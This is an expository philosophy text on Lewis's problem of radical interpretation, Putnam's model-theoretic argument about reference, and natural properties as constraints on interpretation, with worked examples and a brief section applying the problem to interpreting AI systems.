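On the sensible interpretation, the value of ordering soup is (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × −10) / 0.50 = 8. This is more than 2, so Karl orders it. On the perverse interpretation, the same products are added in the opposite order, and the value is (0.05 × −10 + 0.45 × 10) / 0.50 = 8, so Karl still orders soup. But on this interpretation, he is 90 percent sure that his order has filled the unseen world with agony, and he wants that outcome.

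We have to exchange the values along with the probabilities. If we exchange only the probabilities, the value of ordering becomes (0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × −10) / 0.50 = −8, and Karl should order nothing. The perverse desire makes up for the perverse belief, as it did when Karl took his umbrella in order to get wet. We could cite Karl's experience of umbrellas against that earlier belief, but no experience counts against this one, because the nasty world contains exactly the same experiences as the ordinary one.

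For the general proof, we sort all the worlds into classes of what Lewis calls equivalent worlds, which are alike in the subject's evidence and behavior. If evidence E or option B is true in one member of a class, it is true in every member, so the worlds where E and B are both true make up complete classes. The value of B after E depends only on two totals from each of these classes, the sum of C(w) and the sum of C(w) × V(w). Exchanging the pairs of C and V values between two worlds in the same class changes the order of the terms in each sum, but not the total. So every option keeps its value after every possible course of evidence, and if the first interpretation fits Karl, the second does too.

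Later evidence cannot distinguish between the interpretations, because it either rules out both soup worlds or raises their probabilities by the same factor. If it raises them from 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.54 and 0.06, for example, ordering soup is still worth (5.4 − 0.6) / 0.60 = 8.

Lewis's own examples include worlds that are horrendous wherever the subject isn't looking, and counterinductive worlds, where the regularities the subject has observed break down everywhere else. Interpreting Karl's whole kind at once doesn't help either, because we can make the same sort of exchange for every member.

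### Why more behavior cannot help

Watching Karl for longer would not rule out the perverse interpretation, because fit already covers everything he would do after any evidence he could get. Asking him what he wants would not help either, since his answers are also behavior, and he gives the same answers in both soup worlds.

Suppose we offer Karl a button that will end all hidden misery, and he presses it. Even this doesn't establish that he is against hidden misery, because all he does is press a button. In some of the worlds where he presses it the misery ends, in others it gets worse, and Karl never finds out which. So we can exchange those worlds as well. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, gives a similar reply to the suggestion that God might let us choose directly whether almost any proposition is true. We would still have to indicate our choice to God, and an interpretation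 only has to account for that act.

In decision theory, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences are rich and orderly enough, only one probability function and one value function (apart from the choice of scale) will yield them. But as Williams points out, their theorems require information about choices that ordinary people like Karl never face, such as whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies.

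Elliott argues that even ordinary preferences can be hard to infer from choices. In his example, Karl is cycling along a path and sees another cyclist coming toward him on the wrong side. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather ride on and let the other cyclist go around him than stop. To test this second preference, we might make it impossible for Karl to change lanes and see what he does. But if Karl discovers this, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't change lanes either, and stop. We would then have changed his beliefs, so his stopping wouldn't show what he preferred before.

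Williams notes that we can construct deviant interpretations in other ways than by exchanging worlds. We could put the whole probability of a class on one of its members, spread it evenly, or say that Karl has no probabilities for anything smaller than a class. Williams develops the argument using what he calls Karl's bubble, the part of the world that settles what evidence Karl gets and what he does. For every world that Karl takes seriously, there is another with the same bubble and nothing outside it. If we exchange these worlds, the resulting interpretation says that Karl believes nothing exists outside his bubble. If the two interpretations are equally good, there is no fact about whether Karl has ever had a thought about the early universe.

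The size of the bubble depends on what we count as evidence and action. If Karl's evidence includes the stars he sees, his bubble has to reach the stars. If it includes only patterns of sensation, and his actions are only inner efforts of will, the bubble shrinks to Karl's own mind. Williams points out that this is very close to the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who held that we can't think about objects outside the mind. Berkeley concluded that there are no such objects, but most philosophers would rather conclude that interpretation has further constraints.

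### How much the proof depends on its model

Lewis describes his simplifications as "dire". He leaves out first-person beliefs, intentions, changes in basic values, the limits of people's logical abilities and the causal side of acting for a reason. He conjectures that a better model would still allow perverse interpretations.

The model also treats Karl as perfectly rational. Many critics think Lewis's theory requires this of everyone, because they take him to say that the correct interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible, given his evidence and behavior. Elliott calls this reading a myth. Lewis does say that a person's attitudes are roughly those that best rationalize his behavior, but Elliott argues that the best rationalization may not be the one that makes him most rational. Suppose Karl pushes a door marked "pull". We could interpret him as rational by saying he wanted to test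 the hinges, but it is more sensible to say he wasn't paying attention.

Elliott has good evidence for his reading. Lewis warns against interpretations that make people too rational, and that warning would make no sense if more rationality were always better. In *Reduction of Mind*, he says that people need only "near-enough rationality" to have beliefs and desires. Elliott takes this to mean that they must be more rational than irrational overall, but can still make mistakes.

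Lowering the standard of rationality answers critics who reject Lewis's theory because nobody is ideally rational, but it doesn't help with the exchange of worlds. The perverse interpretation makes Karl exactly as rational as the sensible one does, so both meet the lower standard. Knowing which mistakes people typically make, such as exaggerating vivid dangers, might help, but it would go beyond fit because it would be a presumption about what people are apt to believe.

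Williams finds a more serious gap. The proof relies on evidential decision theory, in which we weight the possible outcomes of an act by how likely they are given that Karl performs it. Lewis favored causal decision theory, in which we consider how likely each causal background is, whatever Karl does, and what his act would be worth against each one. The two theories can disagree when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

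In the café, there are two causal backgrounds. Against the harmless background, ordering soup has no hidden effects. Against the harmful one, it sets off the hidden agony. Suppose that the worlds where Karl orders nothing divide between the backgrounds in the same proportion as the soup worlds, so the sensible interpretation is this:

| | Harmless background | Harmful background |
| --- | --- | --- |
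| Soup | C 0.45, V 10 | C 0.05, V −10 |
| No soup | C 0.45, V 2 | C 0.05, V 2 |

The backgrounds have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so ordering soup is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × −10 = 8, as before. If we exchange only the two soup worlds, each background has a probability of 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, and ordering soup is worth 0.5 × −10 + 0.5 × 10 = 0. Ordering nothing is still worth 2, so Karl should not order soup, and the perverse interpretation no longer fits. In Williams's own example, a similar exchange lowers the value of an act from 7.8 to −45.

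But Williams also shows how to repair the argument by exchanging the whole backgrounds, which means exchanging the two worlds in the bottom row as well as the two in the top row. The harmful background then has a probability of 0.9, and soup is worth 10 against it, so ordering is worth 8 again and ordering nothing is worth 2. The repair works as long as Karl's evidence and options are compatible with both backgrounds, and the bubble worlds are designed to meet this condition. So Lewis's simple exchange fails by his own standards of rational choice, but the repaired argument still supports his conclusion.

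### Principles of humanity

To break the tie, Lewis adds principles of humanity. Like Charity, they favor attitudes that we would find reasonable in someone who has lived Karl's life, but they have a more definite job, which is to choose among interpretations that fit equally well. In *Reduction of Mind*, in a passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis lists three kinds of limit:

- Limits on basic desires. Tastes differ, but a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible.
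- Limits on inductive bias, which is what a person finds plausible before he has any evidence. Karl should not start out nearly certain that the world is different wherever he isn't looking.
- Limits on content. Some properties are so gerrymandered that we should not assume anyone has beliefs or desires about them.

All three are presumptions that facts about a person can overturn. Lewis illustrates this with Saul Kripke's example of "quadding", which is the same as adding for small numbers but gives the answer 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain bound. Suppose Karl has never worked with numbers above the bound, and would give up if asked to try. Then nothing he does shows whether he intends to add or to quadd. Lewis says Karl intends to add, because addition is the more natural operation and therefore the default. Karl could still intend to quadd if he deliberately chose to, for instance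 to tease the philosophers, because he would then be in states that fit addition badly.

The limit on content requires a distinction between natural and unnatural properties. In Lewis's example, the limit excludes the desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

The limit on inductive bias seems to need the distinction as well. If we say that Karl expects unobserved things to resemble the things he has observed, we have to say in what respects, because emeralds first seen after 2100 would perfectly continue the pattern of being grue if they were blue. We can't avoid appealing to naturalness by saying that Karl should extend the patterns that we would extend, because our own beliefs need interpreting too. Everything we have said and done so far fits the hypothesis that we expect emeralds to be grue, so we would still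 have to explain what makes our expectations about green rather than grue.

The limit on basic desires is different. We find a craving for a saucer of mud unintelligible because we can't see what would be good about having one. It is hard to see how naturalness could explain that, since mud is no more gerrymandered than soup, and agony is not obviously a less natural property than comfort.

Fixing what Karl believes doesn't fix what he wants. Another interpretation keeps the sensible probabilities from the first table, 0.45 for the ordinary soup world and 0.05 for the nasty one, but makes the ordinary world worth 7 to Karl and the nasty one 17. Ordering soup is then worth (0.45 × 7 + 0.05 × 17) / 0.50 = 8, so this interpretation fits too. It gives Karl sensible beliefs about the café, but he hopes that he is wrong and that his lunch will cause agony. Only a limit on basic desires excludes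 this interpretation, and naturalness does little to support that limit.

Some philosophers doubt that naturalness can help fix the content of thought at all. Stalnaker observes that we can apply the preference for natural properties to a language by favoring them as the meanings of its predicates, but a pattern of behavior has no predicates. He considers counting a set of worlds as a possible belief state only if some theory with suitably natural predicates picks it out. He suspects that this restriction would be too weak, since we can reconcile almost any belief with almost any behavior by adjusting the desires, without using any of the sets it excludes. Williams also finds it much harder to extend the idea to thoughts that are not like sentences.

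The café example supports Stalnaker's objection about desires, but the objection has less force against inductive bias. There, naturalness can affect C directly, by giving more probability to worlds where natural patterns continue, and we don't need to find any predicates in Karl's head. We would still need a way to grade properties for this purpose.

Elliott finds naturalness mostly a distraction and points out that it was only ever one of several factors in Lewis's principles of humanity. He is right that critics have often treated it as the whole theory. But Lewis writes that "We have no notion how to solve the problem of interpretation" if all properties are equally eligible. The difficulty with green and grue suggests that he needs the distinction between natural and unnatural properties at least to say what a reasonable inductive bias is.

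For Lewis, part of what it is for a state to have a certain content is that the best interpretation assigns it that content, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation good. So we cannot first find out what people think about and then check whether it is natural. He is not claiming that people happen to take an interest in natural properties, as a psychologist might discover, or that properties become natural because people think about them.

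### From Karl to computers

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's problem to AI systems. He replaces the physical facts about Karl with the computational facts about a system and any relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The problem is to derive the system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes from all these facts. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows attitudes in a thin sense, in which even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

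Chalmers proposes that researchers build "thought logging" systems, which would keep a running record of an AI system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Lewis did not consider interpreting Karl a practical task, because nobody could know enough about Karl's brain. Researchers can inspect nearly everything in an AI system and can run it in new situations.

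Some current methods already resemble the principles of fit. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, which showed what that activity tracks. To test how the activity affects the network's moves, they altered the part that stood for a black piece on a certain square so that it stood for a white one. The network then made moves that suited the altered board.

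Chalmers acknowledges that theories based only on how a system uses a state often leave its content indeterminate, and he notes that philosophers increasingly combine use with information about what the state tracks. But Lewis's principles of fit already cover both causes and effects, and the perverse interpretations satisfy them anyway. Suppose a pattern of activity in a network tracks misery in everything the network observes. It tracks the property of being miserable if observed and comfortable if not observed equally well. (Researchers who try to learn an agent's reward function from its behavior meet a parallel difficulty.)

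Chalmers also grants that AI systems may have a psychology quite unlike ours, but he still expects them to obey some version of the principle that an agent who wants something does what it believes will bring that about. This is a principle of fit, and Karl obeys it in the café whether he wants his soup or the agony. To choose between those interpretations, we had to rely on our sense of what a human might reasonably want and expect, and it is much less clear what we should find reasonable in a machine.

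## Putnam's argument that reference is up for grabs

Hilary Putnam found that language, like thought in Lewis's account, allows too many interpretations. Suppose we write down everything Karl accepts about the world and ask what his words stand for. Putnam argues that if the list is consistent and the world contains enough things, we can always assign referents to the words so that everything on the list comes out true. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) calls this conclusion incredible and looks for the premise to reject.

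In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) directs the argument against what he calls metaphysical realism. On this view, the world is independent of how we represent it, and each word stands in one definite relation to some part or kind of part of it. Truth depends on that relation, so a theory could pass every test we might devise and still be false. For example, we might all be brains in a vat with an excellent theory of a world we have never encountered. Putnam argues that realists can't make sense of an ideal theory that is false.

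### Fixing every word by description

Listeners to the detective's story about Mr. Body could work out who X was because they already understood "attic", "bomb" and "lead pipe". Lewis thinks many words get their referents this way, from descriptions in words we already have, and that several new words can get theirs together. But this doesn't explain how the old words got their referents.

What Lewis calls global descriptivism treats Karl's whole vocabulary as the detective treats "X", "Y" and "Z". On this view, Karl's total theory introduces all his words at once, and the correct interpretation is whichever one makes that theory true, or several if there are ties.

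The detective's story can turn out to be false because "bomb" and "attic" have meanings that don't depend on it. Under global descriptivism, no words have such independent meanings, so "set a bomb in the attic" means whatever it has to mean for the theory to be true.

### Nana, the mat and the tree

A very small world shows how easily we can reassign referents. It contains a cat called Nana, a mat and a tree, and Nana is on the mat. We now replace Nana with the mat, the mat with the tree, and the tree with Nana, wherever they occur in the interpretation of Karl's words. (A rearrangement like this, which sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out, is a permutation.)

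| Karl's word | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Nana" | names Nana | names the mat |
| "cat" | true of Nana | true of the mat |
| "mat" | true of the mat | true of the tree |
| "tree" | true of the tree | true of Nana |
| "is on" | relates Nana to the mat | relates the mat to the tree |

"Nana is a cat" is still true, because "Nana" now names the mat and "cat" is now true of the mat. "Nana is on a mat" is still true, because "is on" now relates the mat to the tree and "mat" is now true of the tree. "Nana is a tree" is still false, because "tree" is now true only of Nana the cat, not of the mat.

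The same holds for every sentence Karl can build from these words. If p is the permutation, an object a is in the extension of a word (the set of things the word is true of) exactly when p(a) is in the shifted extension. So all the simple sentences keep their truth values, as do sentences built from them with "not" and "and". Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values, because p maps the set of three objects onto itself.

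Waiting for something to change would not expose the shifted interpretation. If Nana gets off the mat, the extension of "is on" becomes empty on both the ordinary and the shifted interpretation, so "Nana is on a mat" becomes false on both at the same moment.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, gives the example of swapping cats and dogs, so that "cat" is true of dogs and "dog" is true of cats, and adjusting all the other predicates to fit. Again, no sentence changes its truth value. So even if we knew which of Karl's sentences were true, we couldn't work out from this what his words refer to.

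### Making a false theory true

*Model-theory v. fictionalism* treats the permutation argument separately from a second argument of Putnam's. A permutation leaves false sentences false, so Putnam needs a stronger result to give a realist reason to think that an ideal theory must be true.

Suppose Karl is badly mistaken about the small world. He thinks that Nana is a tree, that there are exactly two cats, and that Nana is on both of them. No permutation will make this true, because "cat" was true of one thing and would still be true of one thing after any permutation. But we can construct a new interpretation from the theory itself:

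1. Since the theory is consistent, it has a model, which is a collection of objects with an interpretation that makes the theory true of them. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 will do. "Nana" names 1, "tree" is true of 1, "cat" is true of 2 and 3, and "is on" relates 1 to 2 and to 3.
2. Pair the numbers with the things in the world: 1 with Nana, 2 with the mat and 3 with the tree.
3. Let each word apply to the things paired with its numbers. "Tree" is then true of Nana, "cat" is true of the mat and the tree, and "is on" relates Nana to both.

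Under global descriptivism, everything Karl thinks is true unless he contradicts himself or is wrong about how many things there are. A theory that requires four cats, for example, can't be true in a world of only three objects.

Putnam's ideal theory is far richer than Karl's. It is complete, simple and elegant, it predicts every observation correctly, and it correctly implies that there are infinitely many things. Putnam takes a model of the theory with as many objects as the world, pairs the model's objects with the world's, as above, and uses the pairing to carry the interpretation over to the world. He points out that the new interpretation fits observation. If Karl seems to see a cow in front of him, the ideal theory includes the sentence "There is a cow in front of me", and that sentence is true on the new interpretation. A realist who insists that the theory might still be false must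 say that this isn't the intended interpretation. Putnam asks what could make a different interpretation the intended one.

Lewis notes that the construction works equally well for a theory that is far from ideal, so it is puzzling that Putnam mentions only ideal ones. Lewis suggests that Putnam may want words to refer to whatever our theory would describe after every possible improvement. Similarly, the detective could say that "Jack the Ripper" means the person described by the final theory of the murders, even if nobody ever completes it.

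In *Models and Reality*, Putnam relies mainly on the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. It concerns first-order theories, in which "every" and "some" range over objects but not over properties of objects. If such a theory has a countable vocabulary and is true of any collection, it is true of a countable one, whose members we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. This applies even to set theory, which entails that the real numbers are uncountable. The theorem doesn't lead to a contradiction, because "uncountable" here means only that nothing inside the collection pairs its real numbers with its whole numbers, and a pairing may exist outside it.

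Putnam concludes that neither the axioms of set theory nor all the measurements anyone could make would fix what we mean by "set". But Lewis points out that the argument about reference doesn't need the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. A consistent theory has a model, and we can copy that model onto any world with enough things. The theorem adds only that any infinite number of things is enough. Without it, an ideal theory might be wrong about which infinite size the world has, but that isn't the kind of error realists had in mind.

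### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman had used the central step of Putnam's argument half a century earlier. Bertrand Russell claimed in 1927 that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning the pattern of relations among things but not what those relations are. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains structure with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and join the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group.

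The drawing tells us something about the group because we know that the lines stand for acquaintance. But Russell could say only that the world has a certain structure under some relation or other. Newman objects that this is true of any collection of the right size. We can pair its members with the dots of any drawing with that many dots, and count two members as related if their dots are joined. Demopoulos and Friedman argue in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that Russell's view would leave us nothing to discover about the world except how many things it contains. Yet people had to find out from evidence whether matter consists of atoms.

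Newman thinks it would not help Russell to count only real relations, and not ones we make up by listing pairs, because useless real relations are easy to find. If we label four events a, α, β and γ, "labeled with letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that links the first event to each of the others. To exclude relations like this, Russell would have to say that some relations are more important than others. Importance would then be one of the basic features of the world, which Newman found absurd, though Lewis later accepted something very similar.

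In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers describes Putnam's argument as Newman's problem applied to global descriptivism. If a theory has to provide the meanings of all its own words, apart from logical words such as "not" and "every", it amounts to the claim that some things stand in some relations or other.

### Just more theory

An obvious response is that causation connects words to things. Suppose "cat" refers to whatever regularly causes Karl to say "cat". Nana causes him to say it and the mat doesn't, so the shifted interpretation seems wrong.

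Putnam replies that the realist has added a causal theory of reference to the total theory, and that this is "just adding more theory". The word "causes" needs an interpretation as much as "cat" does. In the small world, we can add Karl's utterances to the list of objects, leave them unshifted, and shift "causes" along with the other words, so that it relates the mat to an utterance exactly when Nana causes that utterance. On the shifted interpretation, the sentence "Cats cause Karl to say 'cat'" is true because Nana causes Karl's utterances, but it describes the mat standing in the shifted relation to them.

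Putnam would give the same reply to any other constraint the realist proposes. We can add it to the total theory and reinterpret its words.

Lewis answers that this misunderstands what a constraint is. A correct interpretation has to conform to the constraint, not just make a statement of it true. Similarly, a swimmer who has to stay between two ropes can't comply by changing what "between" means. The shifted interpretation makes the sentence about causation true, but it violates the causal constraint because the mat doesn't cause Karl to say "cat".

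Other philosophers had already made this reply about causation. Vergauwen (1998), in *Models, Reference and Reality*, quotes Brueckner and Glymour, who hold that causal relations themselves help to fix reference, whatever the word "cause" means. Vergauwen objects that the realist then has to show when a causal connection is independent of language. This doesn't seem hard in Nana's case, since she could startle Karl into shouting even if no language had a word for causing.

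On Chalmers's account, a theory-internal constraint affects reference because speakers accept it or are inclined to judge in accordance with it, while a theory-external one would affect reference even if no speaker had ever thought of it. Writing down a theory-external constraint and adding it to our theory doesn't make it theory-internal.

### Does Lewis beg the question?

Lewis has to use words to state his constraint, and Putnam can ask what gives those words their reference. Lewis imagines the dispute as a game between a Challenger and a Respondent. When the Respondent describes a constraint, the Challenger asks how the words of the description got definite referents. If the Respondent appeals to the same constraint, he begs the question, and if he appeals to another, the Challenger asks again. Lewis concedes that the Respondent can't win, but argues that the Respondent may still have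 described the right constraint, in words that have definite referents because of that constraint.

This answer wouldn't convince someone who doubts that any word has a definite referent, but Lewis doesn't need it to, because Putnam set out to show that realism fails on its own terms. A realist who accepts the causal constraint thinks that "causes" refers to causation. To refute her, Putnam needs the premise that nothing outside our theory could connect the word with causation. She denies that premise, and restating it as a challenge doesn't prove it.

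The Challenger also needs words with definite meanings. Putnam's argument is about interpretations, models and one-to-one pairings, and if those words are as indefinite as "cat" is supposed to be, it is unclear what he has proved. He could say that he is borrowing them from the realist to argue against her on her own terms. But then he should also let her use "causes" with a definite meaning.

So Lewis's distinction blocks the refutation, but it doesn't show that any constraint exists. To show that, Lewis relies on the fact that our language has a fairly definite interpretation. In his 1983 paper he calls this a Moorean fact, after G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than of any philosophical premise that implied he didn't. If global descriptivism conflicts with this fact, we should give up global descriptivism. Lewis offers little to persuade someone who is less certain that "cat"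 has a definite referent.

Lewis sees a better reason for thinking that every constraint is just more theory. We created language, so it is natural to suppose that we decide how its words refer. Putnam writes, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If that were right, we would have to establish a constraint by saying or thinking something, and whatever we said or thought would become part of our total theory. Lewis concludes that we don't establish the constraint. On his view, our words and thoughts don't settle what we refer to, or even what it takes to refer to something.

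This also explains why one of Putnam's exceptions is odd. He allows that his argument wouldn't trouble a Platonist who believes the mind can grasp its objects by some supernatural power, though he finds that view unscientific. Lewis asks why having Nana in the grasp of such a power would be better than holding her in our hands. If "grasps" is as open to reinterpretation as "causes", the Platonist is no better off than anyone else. But if the Platonist may appeal to grasping itself, other realists may appeal to causation itself.

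### What Putnam wanted instead

Putnam doesn't think we are really unsure whether "cat" refers to cats or dogs. He blames the puzzle on the realist's assumption that we could know everything about how to use a language and still need to find an interpretation for it. He prefers to explain understanding by our ability to verify sentences, or recognize what counts as evidence for them. On this account, "'Cat' refers to cats" is trivial, and we can dismiss the interpretation that exchanges cats and dogs because we don't intend "cat" to refer to dogs.

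Lewis thinks that even if the argument succeeded, it would damage the realist's account of meaning and knowledge but leave most of realism intact. Traditional anti-realists doubt that a world exists independently of us, or that our words can refer to it. In Putnam's argument, the world exists and has parts, but our words can refer to those parts in far too many ways.

Van Fraassen accepts Putnam's argument but thinks the paradox disappears when we consider a language's users as well as the language itself. He therefore sees no need for Lewis's natural properties. His approach may reassure someone who wonders what their own word "cat" refers to, but it is less helpful for interpreting Karl, the subject of Lewis's radical interpretation. An interpreter who knows all the physical facts about Karl can take her own language for granted and still have to decide whether his word "Nana" names a cat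 or a mat.

Putnam himself came to think that the mistake was deeper. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, he maintains that the argument was sound but rejects some of its assumptions, which he says almost all philosophers since Descartes, including his critics, had shared. Philosophers still disagree about the wider question of whether truth is correspondence, and Dasgupta returned to it in a 2026 draft.

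### Karl's words and Karl's thoughts

Lewis grants that Putnam leaves out a good deal. Putnam treats language as a body of statements, but people also use it in conversation. There they have intentions toward one another and expectations about what others will say. On Method 2, we settle Karl's beliefs and desires first and use them to work out when his sentences are true. If Karl believes that Nana is a tree and says so, then by Truthfulness his sentence means that Nana is a tree, and it is false. We can't choose a different interpretation just because it would make the sentence true.

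Method 2 is less effective against permutations. If we shift the referents in every possible world, each sentence is still true in the same worlds. Karl's beliefs about when to say "Nana is a cat" therefore fit the shifted interpretation too. Lewis could tolerate this sort of indeterminacy about "Gavagai", but it is much harder to accept that "Nana" might name a mat. Karl's beliefs and desires also need a definite interpretation, and the exchange of worlds showed that fit alone doesn't provide one. Lewis says starting with attitudes would only move the problem.

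Lewis's reply to Putnam would allow causation to be the missing constraint, but he doesn't think it is. Karl may use "beech" for beeches because he thinks of them as the trees that gave rise to his use of the word. Causation then matters because it is part of the description he associates with the word. Lewis prefers this account, which he calls causal descriptivism, because causes seem to matter for some words and not for others. But this account makes causation part of Karl's theory, so it can't rescue global descriptivism. Lewis instead adopts a suggestion by G. H. Merrill and looks for the constraint in the referents, some of which are more natural than others.

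## How naturalness is measured and traded against use

G. H. Merrill suggested dividing all properties into the natural and the unnatural. Lewis states the suggestion for a simple language whose only non-logical words are predicates. A set may be the extension of a predicate only if its members are exactly the things that share some natural property, and a similar rule covers relations. An interpretation that follows these rules is eligible, and the correct interpretation is an eligible one that makes the ideal theory true. If natural properties are rare, there may be no such interpretation, so even an ideal theory could be false. Merrill was not a realist, but he thought realists should answer Putnam this way.

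We can test Merrill's rule on the small world of Nana, the mat and the tree, assuming for now that being a cat, being a mat and being a tree are all natural. The shifted interpretation makes "cat" true of the mat, which the rule allows because the mat is the only thing in that world with the natural property of being a mat. The rule allows the new assignments for "mat" and "tree" for the same reason. But "is on" now has to relate the mat to the tree exactly when Nana is on the mat, and no natural relation between a mat and a tree varies with a cat's movements. The rule therefore excludes the shifted interpretation.

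### Why naturalness comes in degrees

Lewis considers two sharp lines between natural and unnatural properties and finds both in the wrong place. The first separates the perfectly natural properties from the rest. He expects fundamental physics to find the perfectly natural ones, such as mass, charge, and the colors and flavors of quarks. If predicates could stand only for these, nobody could talk about cats or pencils. The second line separates properties that have a finite definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones from properties that don't. This may let in the property of being a cat, but it also lets in so many highly unnatural properties that Putnam's problem might return.

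Lewis makes naturalness a matter of degree. In *Putnam's Paradox*, he ranks classes by how eligible they are to be referred to, with silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue things. All four rank far above the countless classes whose members have nothing in common. Even an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is somewhat eligible, since he has just referred to it.

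Individual things differ in eligibility too. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that follows a few steps behind him. The density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly at Bruce's surface, but little changes at the edge of the chunk. That makes Bruce a much more eligible referent for a name.

The ranking must be objective to answer Putnam, because he could reinterpret any ranking that we created by theorizing. Lewis argues that anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts an objective distinction among properties. When physicists discovered that neutrinos are not all alike, they must have found that some natural property distinguishes one neutrino from another, since any two things belong to different classes. Putnam called Lewis's elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that if medieval philosophers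 recognized objective divisions in the world, that was to their credit.

### Counting connectives

Lewis measures how natural a property is by the length of the chain of definitions that connects it to the perfectly natural properties. The chains are long for cats and puddles, and far longer for miscellaneous classes. But he never worked out the details. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Lewis on magnetism* quotes a letter in which Lewis says he had always supposed something like this but had no theory of how simple a definition is.

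Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, fills in the details:

1. We start with a canonical language. It has predicates for the perfectly natural properties and for nothing else, plus logical words such as "and", "not", "every" and "is identical to".
2. A definition of a property is a formula in this language that applies, in every possible world, to exactly the things that have the property.
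3. The degree of naturalness of a property is the length of its shortest definition. The lower the number, the more natural the property.
4. The eligibility score of an interpretation is the sum of the degrees of everything it assigns to the words in the vocabulary. Again, lower is better.

Williams suggests counting connectives as a toy measure of length. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, then the property of having both has a length of 1, because its definition contains one connective, "and".

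We can use the same measure on green and grue. Let "observed" be short for "first observed before 2100", and suppose the canonical language has "green", "blue" and "observed" as primitive predicates. Green then scores 0. Grue is (green and observed) or (blue and not observed), which contains two "and"s, an "or" and a "not", so it scores 4.

Now suppose the primitive predicates are "grue", "bleen" and "observed". Grue scores 0, and green is defined as (grue and observed) or (bleen and not observed), which scores 4.

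| | "Green" and "blue" as primitives | "Grue" and "bleen" as primitives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of green | 0 | 4 |
| Score of grue | 4 | 0 |

Green has a shorter definition than grue only if we have already chosen a language better suited to green, so the comparison depends entirely on which language is canonical. Lewis thinks objective facts about properties determine which language that is, because some properties are perfectly natural whatever language anyone speaks.

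In a language of fundamental physics, green would also need a long definition. Suppose that green and blue took 1,000 connectives each and "observed" took 500. Our definition of grue would then have 1,000 + 1,000 + 2 × 500 + 4 = 3,004 connectives, so unless somebody found a much shorter one, grue's definition would be longer than green's by far more than 4 connectives.

The scores also depend on which logical words the canonical language contains. If it has "and" and "not" but no "or", we have to write "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)", and the definition of grue grows to 7 connectives. If it has "if and only if", we can define grue as (green or blue) and (green if and only if observed), which has only 3. Green comes out more natural than grue in both cases, but the choice of logical words might change the ranking of two properties with closer scores.

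Adding up the scores of different words requires real numbers and not just a ranking. Williams imagines three interpretations, A, B and C, of a language whose only predicates are "rock", "tree" and "human". Here is his example with some numbers filled in:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Rock" | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| "Tree" | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| "Human" | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 10 |

B has the lowest total. But if we knew only which properties are more natural than which, we could not choose among the three, because A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. Some philosophers would like to treat "more natural than" as basic and avoid defining cats in terms of quarks. They would still have to say how to rank whole interpretations.

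### What use can outweigh

An interpretation on which every predicate stood for positive charge would have a perfect naturalness score of 0. Lewis avoids this absurd result because an interpretation also has to fit the way people use their words. In the simplified setting he shares with Putnam, an interpretation fits use by making the speakers' total theory true. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances naturalness and fit with use.

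This is how Lewis explains why people had words for cats, sticks and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks. If "cat" had stood for positive charge, it would have scored 0, but nearly everything people said about where cats sleep and what they eat would have been false. The property of being a cat fits what people said much better, even though it scores much worse.

The balance between naturalness and use also allows "grue" to mean grue. Suppose that an interpretation gets one penalty point for each connective needed to define a word's meaning and one for each sentence that Karl accepts but the interpretation makes false. The interpretation with the fewest points is correct. Karl has read Goodman, and he accepts ten sentences such as "A grue emerald first seen in 2101 is blue." If his word "grue" means green, the definition adds no points, but the ten sentences are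 false, so the total is 10. If it means grue, the total is only 4, all from connectives, so it means grue. His word "green" still means green. Whatever he has said about the emeralds he has seen is equally true on either interpretation, so only the connectives matter, and green has 0 points to grue's 4.

All this depends on how much a false sentence counts against an interpretation, compared with unnaturalness. If the penalty for a false sentence were only a tenth of a point, interpreting "grue" as green would carry a penalty of 1 point, and Karl couldn't mean grue by it even though he had read the definition. Lewis doesn't set the relative weights. He says the terms of the trade are vague and that this will leave reference moderately indeterminate.

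When two interpretations fit use equally well, naturalness alone should determine which is correct, no matter how much weight it has relative to use. Williams gives the example of "mass" as physicists used it before the twentieth century. What they said fits both rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which includes kinetic energy. If rest mass is the more natural quantity, then Newton was talking about rest mass. Hartry Field, who introduced the example, thought that Newton's word was indeterminate between the two. Lewis also cites it as a case of indeterminacy, but before he brings naturalness into the discussion.

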